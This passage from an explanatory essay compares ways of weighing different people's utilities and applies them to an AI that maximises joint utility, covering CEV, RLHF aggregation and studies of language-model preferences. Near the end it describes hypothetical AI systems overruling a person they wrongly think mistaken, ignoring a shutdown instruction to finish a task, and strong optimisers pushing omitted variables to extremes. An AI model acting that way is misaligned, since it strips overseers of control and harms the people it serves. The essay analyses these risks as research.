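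Her first self would like to eat 55 apples and save 45, while her second self would like to have all 100. To put the two on one scale, the rule divides each self's utility by its maximum, which is 13.45 for the first and 10 for the second. The sum is then highest if she eats about 17 apples on day 1 and 83 on day 2. Day 2 gets most of the apples because both selves value the apples eaten then, which the first self looks forward to, while only the first self values those eaten on day 1.

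The split the rule recommends seems much too austere, and it depends on the assumption that she is indifferent to her past. Peitler and Schlag leave open whether people are indifferent in this way. If the second self also cared about having eaten well on day 1, the rule would recommend a more even split.

The argument also applies to people without present bias. If the first self counts both days fully, she finds 64 apples followed by 36 just as good as 36 followed by 64, since 8 + 6 = 6 + 8. Her second self prefers 36 followed by 64. By the Pareto principle, the planner must prefer it too, so the first self's preferences can't be the whole measure of how well her life goes.

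### A common good as the unit

Another way to get a unit, as in the simplest case that Caradonna and Raines describe, is to count one more unit of some good as the same gain for everybody. Economists call this good the numeraire and usually choose money. Each person's converted utility is then

u / (increase in u from one more unit of the good)

provided that this increase is always the same for that person.

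Peitler and Schlag show that the choice of good used to measure gains can change who gains more. Suppose Ann finds a banana as good as three apples, and Bob finds an apple as good as two bananas. We can give Ann one banana or Bob two apples. With the same preferences, Ann would gain more measured in apples (3 to Bob's 2), but Bob would gain more measured in bananas (4 to Ann's 1).

Even if everyone agrees to use money, the result can differ from the zero-one rule's. In another of their examples, a monopolist charges students $20 and adults $35. If the government banned separate prices, everyone would pay $30. Economists measure the effect by consumer surplus, the difference between what people would be willing to pay and what they do pay:

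| | Separate prices | One price |
|---|---|---|
| Students' surplus | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| Adults' surplus | $61,250 | $80,000 |
| Students on the zero-one scale | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Adults on the zero-one scale | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The ban adds $11,250 to the total surplus. But on a zero-one scale, where 1 is the surplus a person would get if the product were free, a student loses more than an adult gains. With equal numbers of students and adults, the zero-one sum is higher without the ban. The adults could compensate the students and still be better off, but the zero-one scale counts the students' loss because in practice nobody would pay them.

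Using money as the common unit also counts an extra dollar as the same gain for rich and poor, which the economists Robbins criticised would have denied. *Quantifying Inefficiency* describes a proposal that avoids this by equalising the value of a small gain at a poverty line. Another problem is that a money scale gives extra weight to the other preferences of people who care little about money. If a dollar adds only a thousandth as much to a monk's utility as to Ann's, the conversion multiplies his other preferences by a thousand relative to hers. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggests using a broad basket of resources instead of dollars to reduce this risk.

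The numeraire can be the utility gap between two lotteries instead of a good. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) considers people who all prefer one particular lottery to another, and makes the same assumption about combining groups as Baucells and Shapley. Each person's preferences then have a fixed positive weight. We could choose the weights by setting the gap between those two lotteries to 1 for everybody, much as List proposed with deprivation and plenty. But the theorem also allows other weights, including those of the zero-one rule.

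### Bargaining without a common unit

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, which looks for compromises between agents with different goals, objects that equal variance can leave one of them expecting to lose from the deal. In the four-outcome example, equal variance gives Bob 0, so he would refuse if he could get more on his own.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule that starts from what people would get if they failed to agree. If this fallback gives Ann d_A and Bob d_B, the rule picks the outcome, among those that give neither less than the fallback, with the highest

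(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B)

The rule needs no common unit, because multiplying Ann's utilities by 1,000 multiplies every product by 1,000 and leaves the ranking unchanged. Adding a constant to her utilities makes no difference either, because it cancels in the subtraction.

If D is the fallback, A has a product of 0 and B has 0.1, so B is chosen. If lotteries are allowed, the highest product comes from a 44% chance of A and a 56% chance of B, which gives Ann 0.5 and Bob about 0.56. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different solution, which gives each person the same fraction of the most they could gain. In this example, it gives A a 47% chance, and Ann and Bob each get about 0.53.

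The fallback now matters as much as the unit did. If Ann can credibly threaten Bob with E, which is worth −1 to him and 0 to her, Nash's rule raises the chance of A from 44% to 94%. This is a strange way to measure which outcome is better, though it may realistically predict how they would bargain. A planner could choose a fallback that doesn't reward threats, but that choice is a moral judgement, as the choice of unit was.

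A planner who satisfies independence cannot use either bargaining solution, because with one dose of medicine and two patients, both solutions rank a coin toss above giving the dose to either patient outright, as Diamond did. (Multiplying the patients' chances, which produced his preference earlier, is Nash's rule with "no medicine" as the fallback.) Peitler and Schlag therefore propose adding the two people's fractions of their greatest possible gain rather than equalising those fractions. This is the zero-one rule, scaled using only the outcomes that both people consider at least as good as the fallback.

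### Several units for the same preferences

Caradonna and Raines explain how these rules are related. Each of their "virtual" goods, or commodities, is a set of changes to the state of the world that we can apply in different amounts. Write φₜ(x) for the state x with t more units of the commodity. Utilities are comparable if there is a single commodity for which every person s has

uₛ(φₜ(x)) = uₛ(x) + t

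whenever the change is possible. When people are choosing between lotteries, the commodity can be a shift of probability from one outcome to another.

In the four-outcome example, at least three such commodities would do:

| One more unit of the commodity | Scores to add | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts probability from D to B | 10u_A + u_B | A, by 10 to 2 |
| Shifts probability from D equally to A and C | 2u_A + 2u_B | B, by 2.2 to 2 |
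| Raises the chances of A, B and C in the same proportion, at D's expense | log u_A + log u_B | 44% chance of A, 56% chance of B |

Shifting probability from D to B helps Bob ten times as much as Ann on their original scales, so treating the two gains as equal gives her ten times his weight. The second commodity helps them equally, which gives the zero-one sum. The third multiplies both people's expected utilities by the same factor, which adds the same amount to each person's logarithm. Summing the logarithms is equivalent to Nash's rule with D as the fallback. Caradonna and Raines show in general that Harsanyi's sum, relative utilitarianism and the Nash product all add comparable utilities and differ only in the unit.

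They also prove that once a planner accepts a unit, adding utilities is the only rule that uses just the comparisons the unit allows and meets their versions of Arrow's other conditions. This is a good answer to someone who accepts comparisons of utility differences but doubts that we should add them up. It doesn't help us choose between the three rows of the table, and Caradonna and Raines say that choice requires further economic or moral considerations.

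Their test still rules out some scales in common use. In one example, a government can raise the same revenue by taxing either of two goods, and the richest household spends most on the first. If a given percentage increase in everything a household consumes counts as the same gain for each household, taxing the first good does less harm (0.65 versus 0.88). Economists often convert each household's utility into dollars at fixed prices instead. By that measure, taxing the second good does less harm (1.31 versus 1.55). But Caradonna and Raines prove that these dollar figures don't share a unit even under their permissive definition, so adding them makes no sense.

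The theory assumes that everyone's preferences are complete, transitive and smooth, and that there is always some change everybody would welcome. It therefore doesn't apply to pure conflicts of interest. If Ann and Bob had only A and C to choose between, for example, anything that helped one would hurt the other, and there would be no common unit.

### Gaps and cycles

So far Ann has always valued B at 0.1. Suppose that asking her in another way puts it at 0.4:

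| Rule | Ann's B at 0.1 | Ann's B at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | B, by 1.1 to 1 | B, by 1.4 to 1 |
| Equal variance | A, by 2.38 to 2.24 | B, by 2.98 to 2.44 |
| Shift from D to B as the unit | A, by 10 to 2 | A, by 2.5 to 2 |

Under equal variance, the result changes once Ann's value for B passes about 0.17. Her inconsistency also changes her weight relative to Bob's. This change is slight under equal variance, but when the shift from D to B is the unit, her weight falls from ten times his to two and a half times his.

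If 0.1 and 0.4 are the two ends of a gap in Ann's preferences, the planner can use a utility set and accept only rankings that hold for every value between them. B then ranks first under the zero-one rule, A ranks first under the rule based on the shift from D to B, and the two are unranked under equal variance. So a planner who used only one rule could be confident in a ranking that another rule reverses.

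The zero-one rule works well here because the gap is in the middle of Ann's scale, but it works badly when a gap is at either end. If Bob can't say whether D is worth 0 or −1 to him, his scale could be twice as long, and the rule can't rank A against B even though nobody would choose D.

None of the rules applies directly to cyclic preferences, since they all start from utility functions. But the zero-one rule can sometimes handle a cycle. If the car buyer prefers a yacht to any of the three cars, and any of the cars to walking to work, the yacht and walking still fix the ends of her scale. The planner can then place all three cars between 0 and 1 without ranking them. Equal variance needs a utility for every outcome, so a cycle anywhere leaves her weight undefined. A money scale works only if she can put consistent prices on the outcomes. If she would pay to swap B for A, C for B and A for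 C, no set of dollar values fits her choices.

It may be possible to start from people's choices instead. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) uses how often each person picks each option from a menu. For example, if everyone is more than twice as likely to pick x as y, the planner must be at least twice as likely to pick x as y. Ranking options by how often someone picks them from one menu never produces a cycle, though another menu may give a different ranking. But if the planner treats frequency as strength of preference, this approach also relies on a convention, because it gives a decisive person more weight than a hesitant one who cares just as much.

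### Whether the choice matters

No argument so far singles out one rule. More theorems support the zero-one rule than any other, and duplicate outcomes don't affect it. But those theorems rely on axioms that let each person's best and worst outcomes set their scale, and it is hard to see why the best and worst outcomes for Bob should determine how much he counts. The other rules have equally reasonable axioms and equally awkward cases. Just noticeable differences would provide a unit from outside people's preferences, but only if equal steps are equally intense for everyone.

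As with List's conventions, that matters less for a fair compromise than for finding out which outcome is really better. Equal variance and the zero-one rule disagree about A and B although they use the same facts about Ann and Bob, so those facts can't show that either rule gives the right total.

A planner can treat the rules as Sen treated uncertain weights, and accept any ranking that all of them produce. In the four-outcome example, one unit of Bob's utility counts for anywhere from 0.1 to 1.45 units of Ann's under the rules that add utilities, and that range is too wide to rank A against B. But suppose someone finds another outcome, F, worth 0.96 to Ann and 0.5 to Bob. If we add F and recalculate every scale, F ranks above both A and B under all of these rules. Nash's product also ranks F above the other four outcomes. Looking for an outcome like F may therefore be more useful than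 looking for a better argument about scales.

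## What this means for an AI that maximises everyone's joint utility

A human planner who can't find an outcome like F can put the decision off, but an AI that maximises joint utility needs a formula for W before it can rank any outcomes. So its designer has to decide which beings to include in W, where their utility functions come from, what to do about incoherent preferences and which scale to use.

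Suppose the AI must choose between building a road and keeping a wood. Bob prefers the road by 0.5 units of utility. Ann prefers the road by 0.3 when she pictures her drive to work, but the wood by 0.6 when she pictures the trees. Ten foxes would each lose 0.1 if the wood were cleared.

| The designer's choices | Road's lead over the wood |
|---|---|
| Count only people, and ask Ann about her drive | +0.8 |
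| Ask Ann about the trees instead | −0.1 |
| Also double Bob's unit | +0.4 |
| Also count the foxes | −0.6 |

Each choice reverses the result of the row above. A designer who doesn't want to pick one of Ann's answers can treat them as the two ends of a range. If only people count and Bob's unit is unchanged, the road's lead is anywhere from −0.1 to 0.8, so the AI can't rank the plans. If the AI does nothing, the wood stays, so leaving the plans unranked favours the wood unless the designer adds a rule for such cases.

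In 2020 the researcher Seth Baum argued that an AI's designer can't leave three questions to the AI: standing (who counts), measurement (how to find out what they want) and aggregation (how to combine the results). The AI could, for example, study foxes or ask people whether foxes should count, but it would need instructions about whom to ask and how to combine their answers.

### Small differences and strong optimisers

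Human planners also choose how to weight different people's utilities, usually without noticing, but their limited power limits the harm from a slightly wrong formula. Suppose Ann and Bob each gain 1 unit of utility from every tonne of some resource. If Ann's weight is 1 and Bob's is 0.99, the weighted total is highest when Ann gets everything. If Bob's weight is 1.01, it is highest when he does. A government that can move only a little of the resource each year would do little harm by getting the weight slightly wrong, but an AI maximising this total with control of the whole resource would leave one of them with nothing.

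Diminishing returns make the result less extreme. If utility is the square root of what each person gets, a weight of 0.99 gives Bob 49.5% of the resource. But returns needn't diminish if the AI can create new beings, because twice the resources can support twice as many of them. If one kind of mind produces 1% more utility per unit of energy than any other, the AI maximises the total by making only that kind. Estimates of how much a chicken can feel differ by a factor of several hundred, so a designer is very unlikely to get such comparisons right to within 1%.

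A strong optimiser also searches through more options, which makes errors in the formula more likely to determine its choice. If many outcomes are equally good, but the AI's estimate of each contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of ten outcomes will seem about 1.5 units better than it is, on average, and the best-looking of a million will seem almost 5 units better.

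Things the formula leaves out are also at risk. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that an optimiser will often push variables missing from its objective to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them. For instance, an AI using a formula that omits boredom might repeat one excellent experience for ever. Katja Grace, who writes about AI risk, has objected that examples like this involve rather special kinds of small error. Many small errors would indeed do little damage, but the designer doesn't know in advance which ones are harmless.

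### Coherent extrapolated volition

One response is to put as few moral answers as possible into the formula and have the AI work out what people would want on reflection. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) illustrates the idea with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's volition is to have box B. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this to what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together.

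Yudkowsky didn't assume that people have utility functions. He used "spread" for cases where someone's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable, and "muddle" for cases where they contradict each other. Someone who would refuse a banana if she got one, and complain if she didn't, is muddled about bananas. The AI would act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly, and a muddled wish would count for less, whether for or against a proposal. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic, the AI would call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

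This deals with incoherence better than adding up utilities does, because the AI doesn't have to invent a utility function for anyone. The car buyer's cyclic preferences would count as muddle, and the AI could leave her to choose her own car. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, which limits the damage it can do when people's wishes are unclear.

CEV still requires comparisons between people. Yudkowsky wrote that a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. If the AI multiplied the number of people by the strength of their preference, the minority would win when each of its members cared more than six times as much as a member of the majority. Yudkowsky suggested that stronger emotions and a more settled philosophy should give a wish more influence, but he gave no unit for measuring either.

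Yudkowsky also changed his mind about these rules within two days, but left the original text in the paper. He decided that rules about how much agreement the AI needs might suit a world to live in, but that programmers shouldn't fix them in the AI's starting procedure. The starting procedure is meant to find out which procedure people would prefer, and the AI could then switch to that one. The programmers still have to choose where to start. He allowed that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final procedures, or to much the same one.

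Some writers on AI hope for agreement because people's preferences look more alike when we describe them more abstractly. Ann loves bananas and Bob loves strawberries, but both want tasty fruit. That helps if the AI can give each of them what they like, but not when it has to choose between the road and the wood. Even if everyone agrees that the AI should choose whichever is better for the neighbourhood, Ann and Bob may mean different things by "better".

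### Including other sentient beings

Yudkowsky's version extrapolates only human wishes. In 2023 the philosopher Adrià Moret proposed a sentientist version, which would directly take into account the interests of all sentient beings, including animals and any future digital minds. He asks us to imagine an AI that extrapolated only men's wishes, or only those of the chief executive of the company that built it. Those people might, on reflection, care about everyone else just as much, but the people left out should not have to rely on that.

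Moret thinks there is even more reason to worry about animals, because people already cause farmed animals enormous suffering for fairly small benefits. An AI could help a civilisation that doesn't care about animals spread wildlife to other planets, or run detailed simulations that contain suffering minds. He accepts that other considerations might outweigh his argument in practice.

Yudkowsky and Russell have suggested that human concern for animals might be enough to account for animals' interests. If people would care about foxes after reflection, CEV already includes the foxes' interests through those people. Russell also asked why humans should build a machine that cares about animals more than humans do. Moret could answer that a chief executive might ask the same question about his employees.

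Extrapolating a hen's wishes is a harder problem. Yudkowsky measures how far an extrapolated volition is from a person's actual wishes by how difficult it would be to explain the volition to that person. A hen could not understand any explanation, and a hen that could reason about the future of her species would have very little in common with a real one. It would be more sensible for the designer to use the hen's feelings instead of her extrapolated wishes, but the AI would then need an exchange rate between her feelings and people's wishes.

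### Preferences that others should suffer

Some people want others to be hurt. Thomas Cederborg, who studies what goals to give an AI, has used a thought experiment about such people to object to maximising a sum of variance-normalised utilities. Such a sum gives people no special say over preferences that concern them, so a victim's only protection is her own utility's term in the sum.

A calculation shows how little protection that can be. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and somebody tortures Bob in one of them. Bob gives that outcome 0 and the others 1. His standard deviation is 0.3, so he loses 1/0.3, or about 3.3 normalised units, if he is tortured. Everyone else values five of the outcomes at 1 and five at 0, for reasons that have nothing to do with Bob. The torture outcome is one of the five good ones, but they slightly enjoy seeing Bob suffer, so they give it 1.01 instead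 of 1. Their standard deviation is about 0.5, so each of them gains about 0.02 units over the other good outcomes. About 170 such people are enough to outweigh Bob's loss.

If the torture were ten times worse, Bob's standard deviation would also be ten times larger, so he would still lose 3.3 units. He fares even worse under the zero-one rule, because about 100 onlookers are enough to outweigh his loss.

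A unit based on how intensely people feel would give the worse torture more weight, although a large enough crowd could still outweigh it. Harsanyi wanted to exclude malicious preferences from the sum. The designer could instead let Bob veto what others want done to him. But the designer would have to decide which preferences are malicious, or which ones are about Bob. For example, if Bob can veto torture, he may also want to veto a road past his house.

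### Copies of digital minds

Bob loses in this example because he is outnumbered. A digital mind (a conscious being that runs as software) could avoid being outnumbered by copying itself. Suppose Ann prefers A to B by 1, and Bob, now a digital mind, prefers B to A by 0.5. Ann wins until Bob makes two copies, which bring the total for B to 1.5.

The designer could make Bob and his copies split one share of weight, so that nobody gains influence by copying themselves. That seems fair if the weights are like votes. But if all three Bobs have a headache, there are presumably three headaches, and the AI would count them as one. Also, after ten years with different jobs and friends, the copies will be as distinct as triplets, who would each get a full share.

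Differences in mental speed cause a similar problem. If Bob is a digital mind that runs a thousand times faster than Ann's brain, he may experience a thousand hours while she experiences one. A sum of pleasure over time would then give him a thousand times her weight, unless the designer measures time by an ordinary clock rather than by how much time each of them experiences.

People who make digital minds could also choose what those minds want. A company might train a million of them to want the company to prosper, and their preferences could be sincere and coherent. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued in 2021 that people might create digital minds that get far more wellbeing out of the same resources than humans do. An AI that maximises total utility would then have a reason to give those minds nearly everything.

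### Whether AI systems have coherent preferences

Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems have preferences that could be included in a sum of utilities. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They then tried to fit a utility function, with some random noise, to each model's answers.

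The largest models' preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. Larger models also gave more decisive answers, which Mazeika and colleagues take as a sign that their preferences are becoming complete. That evidence is weaker, because the models had to answer "A" or "B" and could not leave a pair of outcomes unranked.

Models' answers also depend on how researchers ask the questions. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between earlier and later rewards. Some changed their answers when the order of the options changed, especially over certain time horizons. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models were fairly coherent about risk and return but responded to irrelevant features of the question. Mazeika and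 colleagues asked each question in both orders and combined the answers. This removes the order bias, but it also makes a model that always picks the first option look indifferent.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, doubt that a single ranking with noise explains the remaining inconsistency. They gave seven smaller models every pair from lists of 50 items, with four wordings and both orders. If a model usually picks A over B and B over C, most simple noise models imply that it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. On nearly every task, nearly every model violated this condition by more than chance would explain. In a set of moral dilemmas, one model chose to sacrifice an athlete rather than an executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice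 the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues got better predictions by assuming that a model draws on several transitive rankings and uses one at a time, similar to what Regenwetter and colleagues proposed for people. For the moral dilemmas, one model needed only one ranking and another needed nearly five. But some models also needed several rankings to say which of two cities has more people, which doesn't depend on values, so the extra rankings may partly reflect confusion about facts.

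The test also assumes that every option is equally noisy, but Mazeika and colleagues let the noise vary between options. Suppose the average values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and A's value is very noisy while the others hardly vary. The model might then pick A over B 54% of the time, B over C almost always, and A over C only 58% of the time. These choices break the condition even though the model has a single ranking.

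Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether these preferences affect anything besides the models' answers when asked to choose. The utility functions they fitted to seven models predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, the sponsor would fund something that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which prize each entry was written for preferred the work with the highly ranked prize 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

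The models could have done better work. When the prompt stressed how important it was to do well, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. A person might also write equally well for a cause she likes and one she doesn't, so the experiment doesn't prove that the models' preferences are empty. But a designer who wants to give a language model a term in W has to decide whether to infer its preferences from its choices or from its effort.

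All of this is about coherence, which is separate from consciousness in AI systems, as it is in firms and animals. In a 2025 welfare assessment of its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that the model consistently avoided harmful tasks, but the company stressed that it didn't know whether the model had experiences. With better evidence about coherence, the designer would know which function to use for an AI system, but not whether the system should have a term in the joint utility function at all.

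### How training combines people's judgements

Developers of language models already combine many people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators see two answers to a question and pick the better one. Developers usually pool these choices to fit a reward function, which scores each answer, and then train the model to produce answers that score well.

Suppose 60 annotators rank three answers in the order X, Y, Z, and another 40 rank them Y, Z, X. Each annotator compares every pair.

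| Answer | Compared with the others, wins | Average |
|---|---|---|
| X | 60% against Y, 60% against Z | 60% |
| Y | 40% against X, 100% against Z | **70%** |
| Z | 40% against X, 0% against Y | 20% |

Suppose 60 annotators rank three answers X, Y, Z, and 40 rank them Y, Z, X. Y gets the highest score, although most annotators prefer X, because the scores order the answers by Borda count, as Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2023. X would have won if the developer hadn't included Z, which nobody likes best. The winner may also not be the answer with the highest total utility. If the 60 annotators value X at 1, Y at 0.1 and Z at 0, and the 40 value Y at 1, Z at 0.9 and X at 0, X has a total of 60 and Y a total of 46.

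Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, find a different voting rule for a model that picks each answer with some probability instead of always giving the highest-scoring one. They assume that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same features of an answer. If annotators never choose at random, and each has the same share of the labelling on every question, pooled training has the same average effect on welfare as a random dictatorship, in which the developer draws one annotator by lot and follows that person's preferences.

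A random dictatorship gives people no reason to lie about what they want, because each person's answer matters only if that person is picked to decide. But it takes no account of how much everyone else loses.

Real annotators choose partly at random, and someone with a strong preference makes fewer mistakes, so pooled choices contain some information about how strong preferences are. In the usual model, an annotator whose utilities for two answers differ by d picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). The probability is 95% when d is 3 and almost 100% when d is 30, so a preference ten times as strong gets hardly any more weight. If one person prefers X by 30 and two prefer Y by 3, X has the higher total utility by 24, but it wins only 36% of the pooled comparisons.

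Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest ways to maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities while limiting the harm to any person or group. That would protect someone in Bob's position better than pooling does. The designer still has to choose the weights and the limits.

### Assistants that allow for gaps

Annotators usually have to pick one of the two answers even if they can't compare them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) explains why forcing this choice could make an AI less willing to accept human control. The paper studies a game in which an AI helps a person whose preferences it has to learn. The AI can act at once, do nothing, or let the person decide whether it should go ahead.

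If Ann is rational, letting her decide whether to stop the AI never makes things worse, because she will stop it only when its plan is bad for her. If she makes mistakes, and the AI is certain that it knows what she wants, it may do better by going ahead without her. But if Ann can't rank the Fabergé egg against the wedding album and the AI makes her choose, she might pick the egg on Monday and the album on Tuesday. The AI would wrongly treat this as a mistake, and so have a reason to overrule her. The remedy is to let her say that she can't compare them, and to use a model of preferences that allows that answer.

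This is a clear improvement when an AI works for one person, since it can ask her what to do or wait. An AI that serves everyone has to decide whom to ask when Ann and Bob disagree. If it acts only when all their utility functions agree, it may hardly ever act, because small gaps add up across a large population.

Benavoli and colleagues would also have the AI give obeying a shutdown instruction absolute priority over its other goals. Like refusing $10 for any risk of death, however small, this violates continuity. The priority protects people from an AI that would ignore the instruction in order to finish a valuable task. But if the AI can never be quite sure that it will notice or obey the instruction, the priority requires it to put all its effort into trying to remove that doubt before it does anything useful.

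### Standards for particular roles

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the aim of satisfying everyone's combined preferences. They think preferences leave out people's reasons and values, and that nobody could carry out the aggregation anyway. They would rather have many AI systems, each following standards that suit its role. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should do what a good assistant would do, even when its user's preferences conflict. The people a system affects should negotiate and agree on its standards.

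This approach needs much less agreement than adding up everyone's utility does. Ann and Bob can agree that a medical assistant must keep their records private without deciding whether Ann's headache is worse than Bob's. The approach also avoids giving one powerful system a single formula to apply to the whole world.

But negotiators still have to decide who takes part, and foxes and people not yet born can't negotiate. The agreement may depend on what each participant could get without one, as in Nash's bargaining rule. Standards for separate roles may also give little guidance on choices that affect everybody, such as whether to fill other planets with wildlife. Somebody will have to make those choices, though a designer would be unwise to leave them to one AI.

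Some of the same researchers have since extended the idea to companies, markets and governments. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to distinguish lasting values from passing wants, so that an app doesn't treat hours of compulsive scrolling as evidence that someone enjoys her friends' company. They call for "thick" models, which record why people value something and not just how they rank it. They concede that these models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

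### Maximising power instead of utility

An AI could also help people pursue their goals without finding out what those goals are. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an AI that increases people's ability to reach many possible goals. In the simplest case, someone who can reliably reach any of k goals has log₂ k bits of power, so two goals give her 1 bit and four give her 2. A goal that she might fail to reach adds less.

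The AI doesn't just add up these bits, because it could then give all the power to a few people. With the settings that Heitzig and Potham favour, each person contributes −1/k to the score:

| Ann's options | Bob's options | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −1 |
| 1,024 | 1 | −1.001 |

No number of extra options for Ann can make up for taking away Bob's last real choice. Nobody can become a utility monster either, because reaching a goal for certain counts as 1 for everyone, however much they want it. The AI would also maximise the score only "softly", favouring higher-scoring actions without always taking the top one, which gives some protection against errors in the formula.

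Heitzig and Potham set out the design choices behind the score and the behaviour each is meant to produce, which makes it easier to see where someone might disagree. One design choice is what counts as a separate goal. Suppose Ann can choose between four colours of pen, and Bob can choose whether to have an operation. Taking away Ann's choice lowers the score from −0.75 to −1.5, but taking away Bob's lowers it only to −1.25. If the AI has to take away one of them, it will take away Bob's. The designer could treat all pens as the same goal and surgery as many different goals, but that requires a judgement about what matters to people, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

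The score also leaves out how people feel. If Ann and Bob have the same options but she is in constant pain, her pain affects the score only by limiting the goals she can reach.
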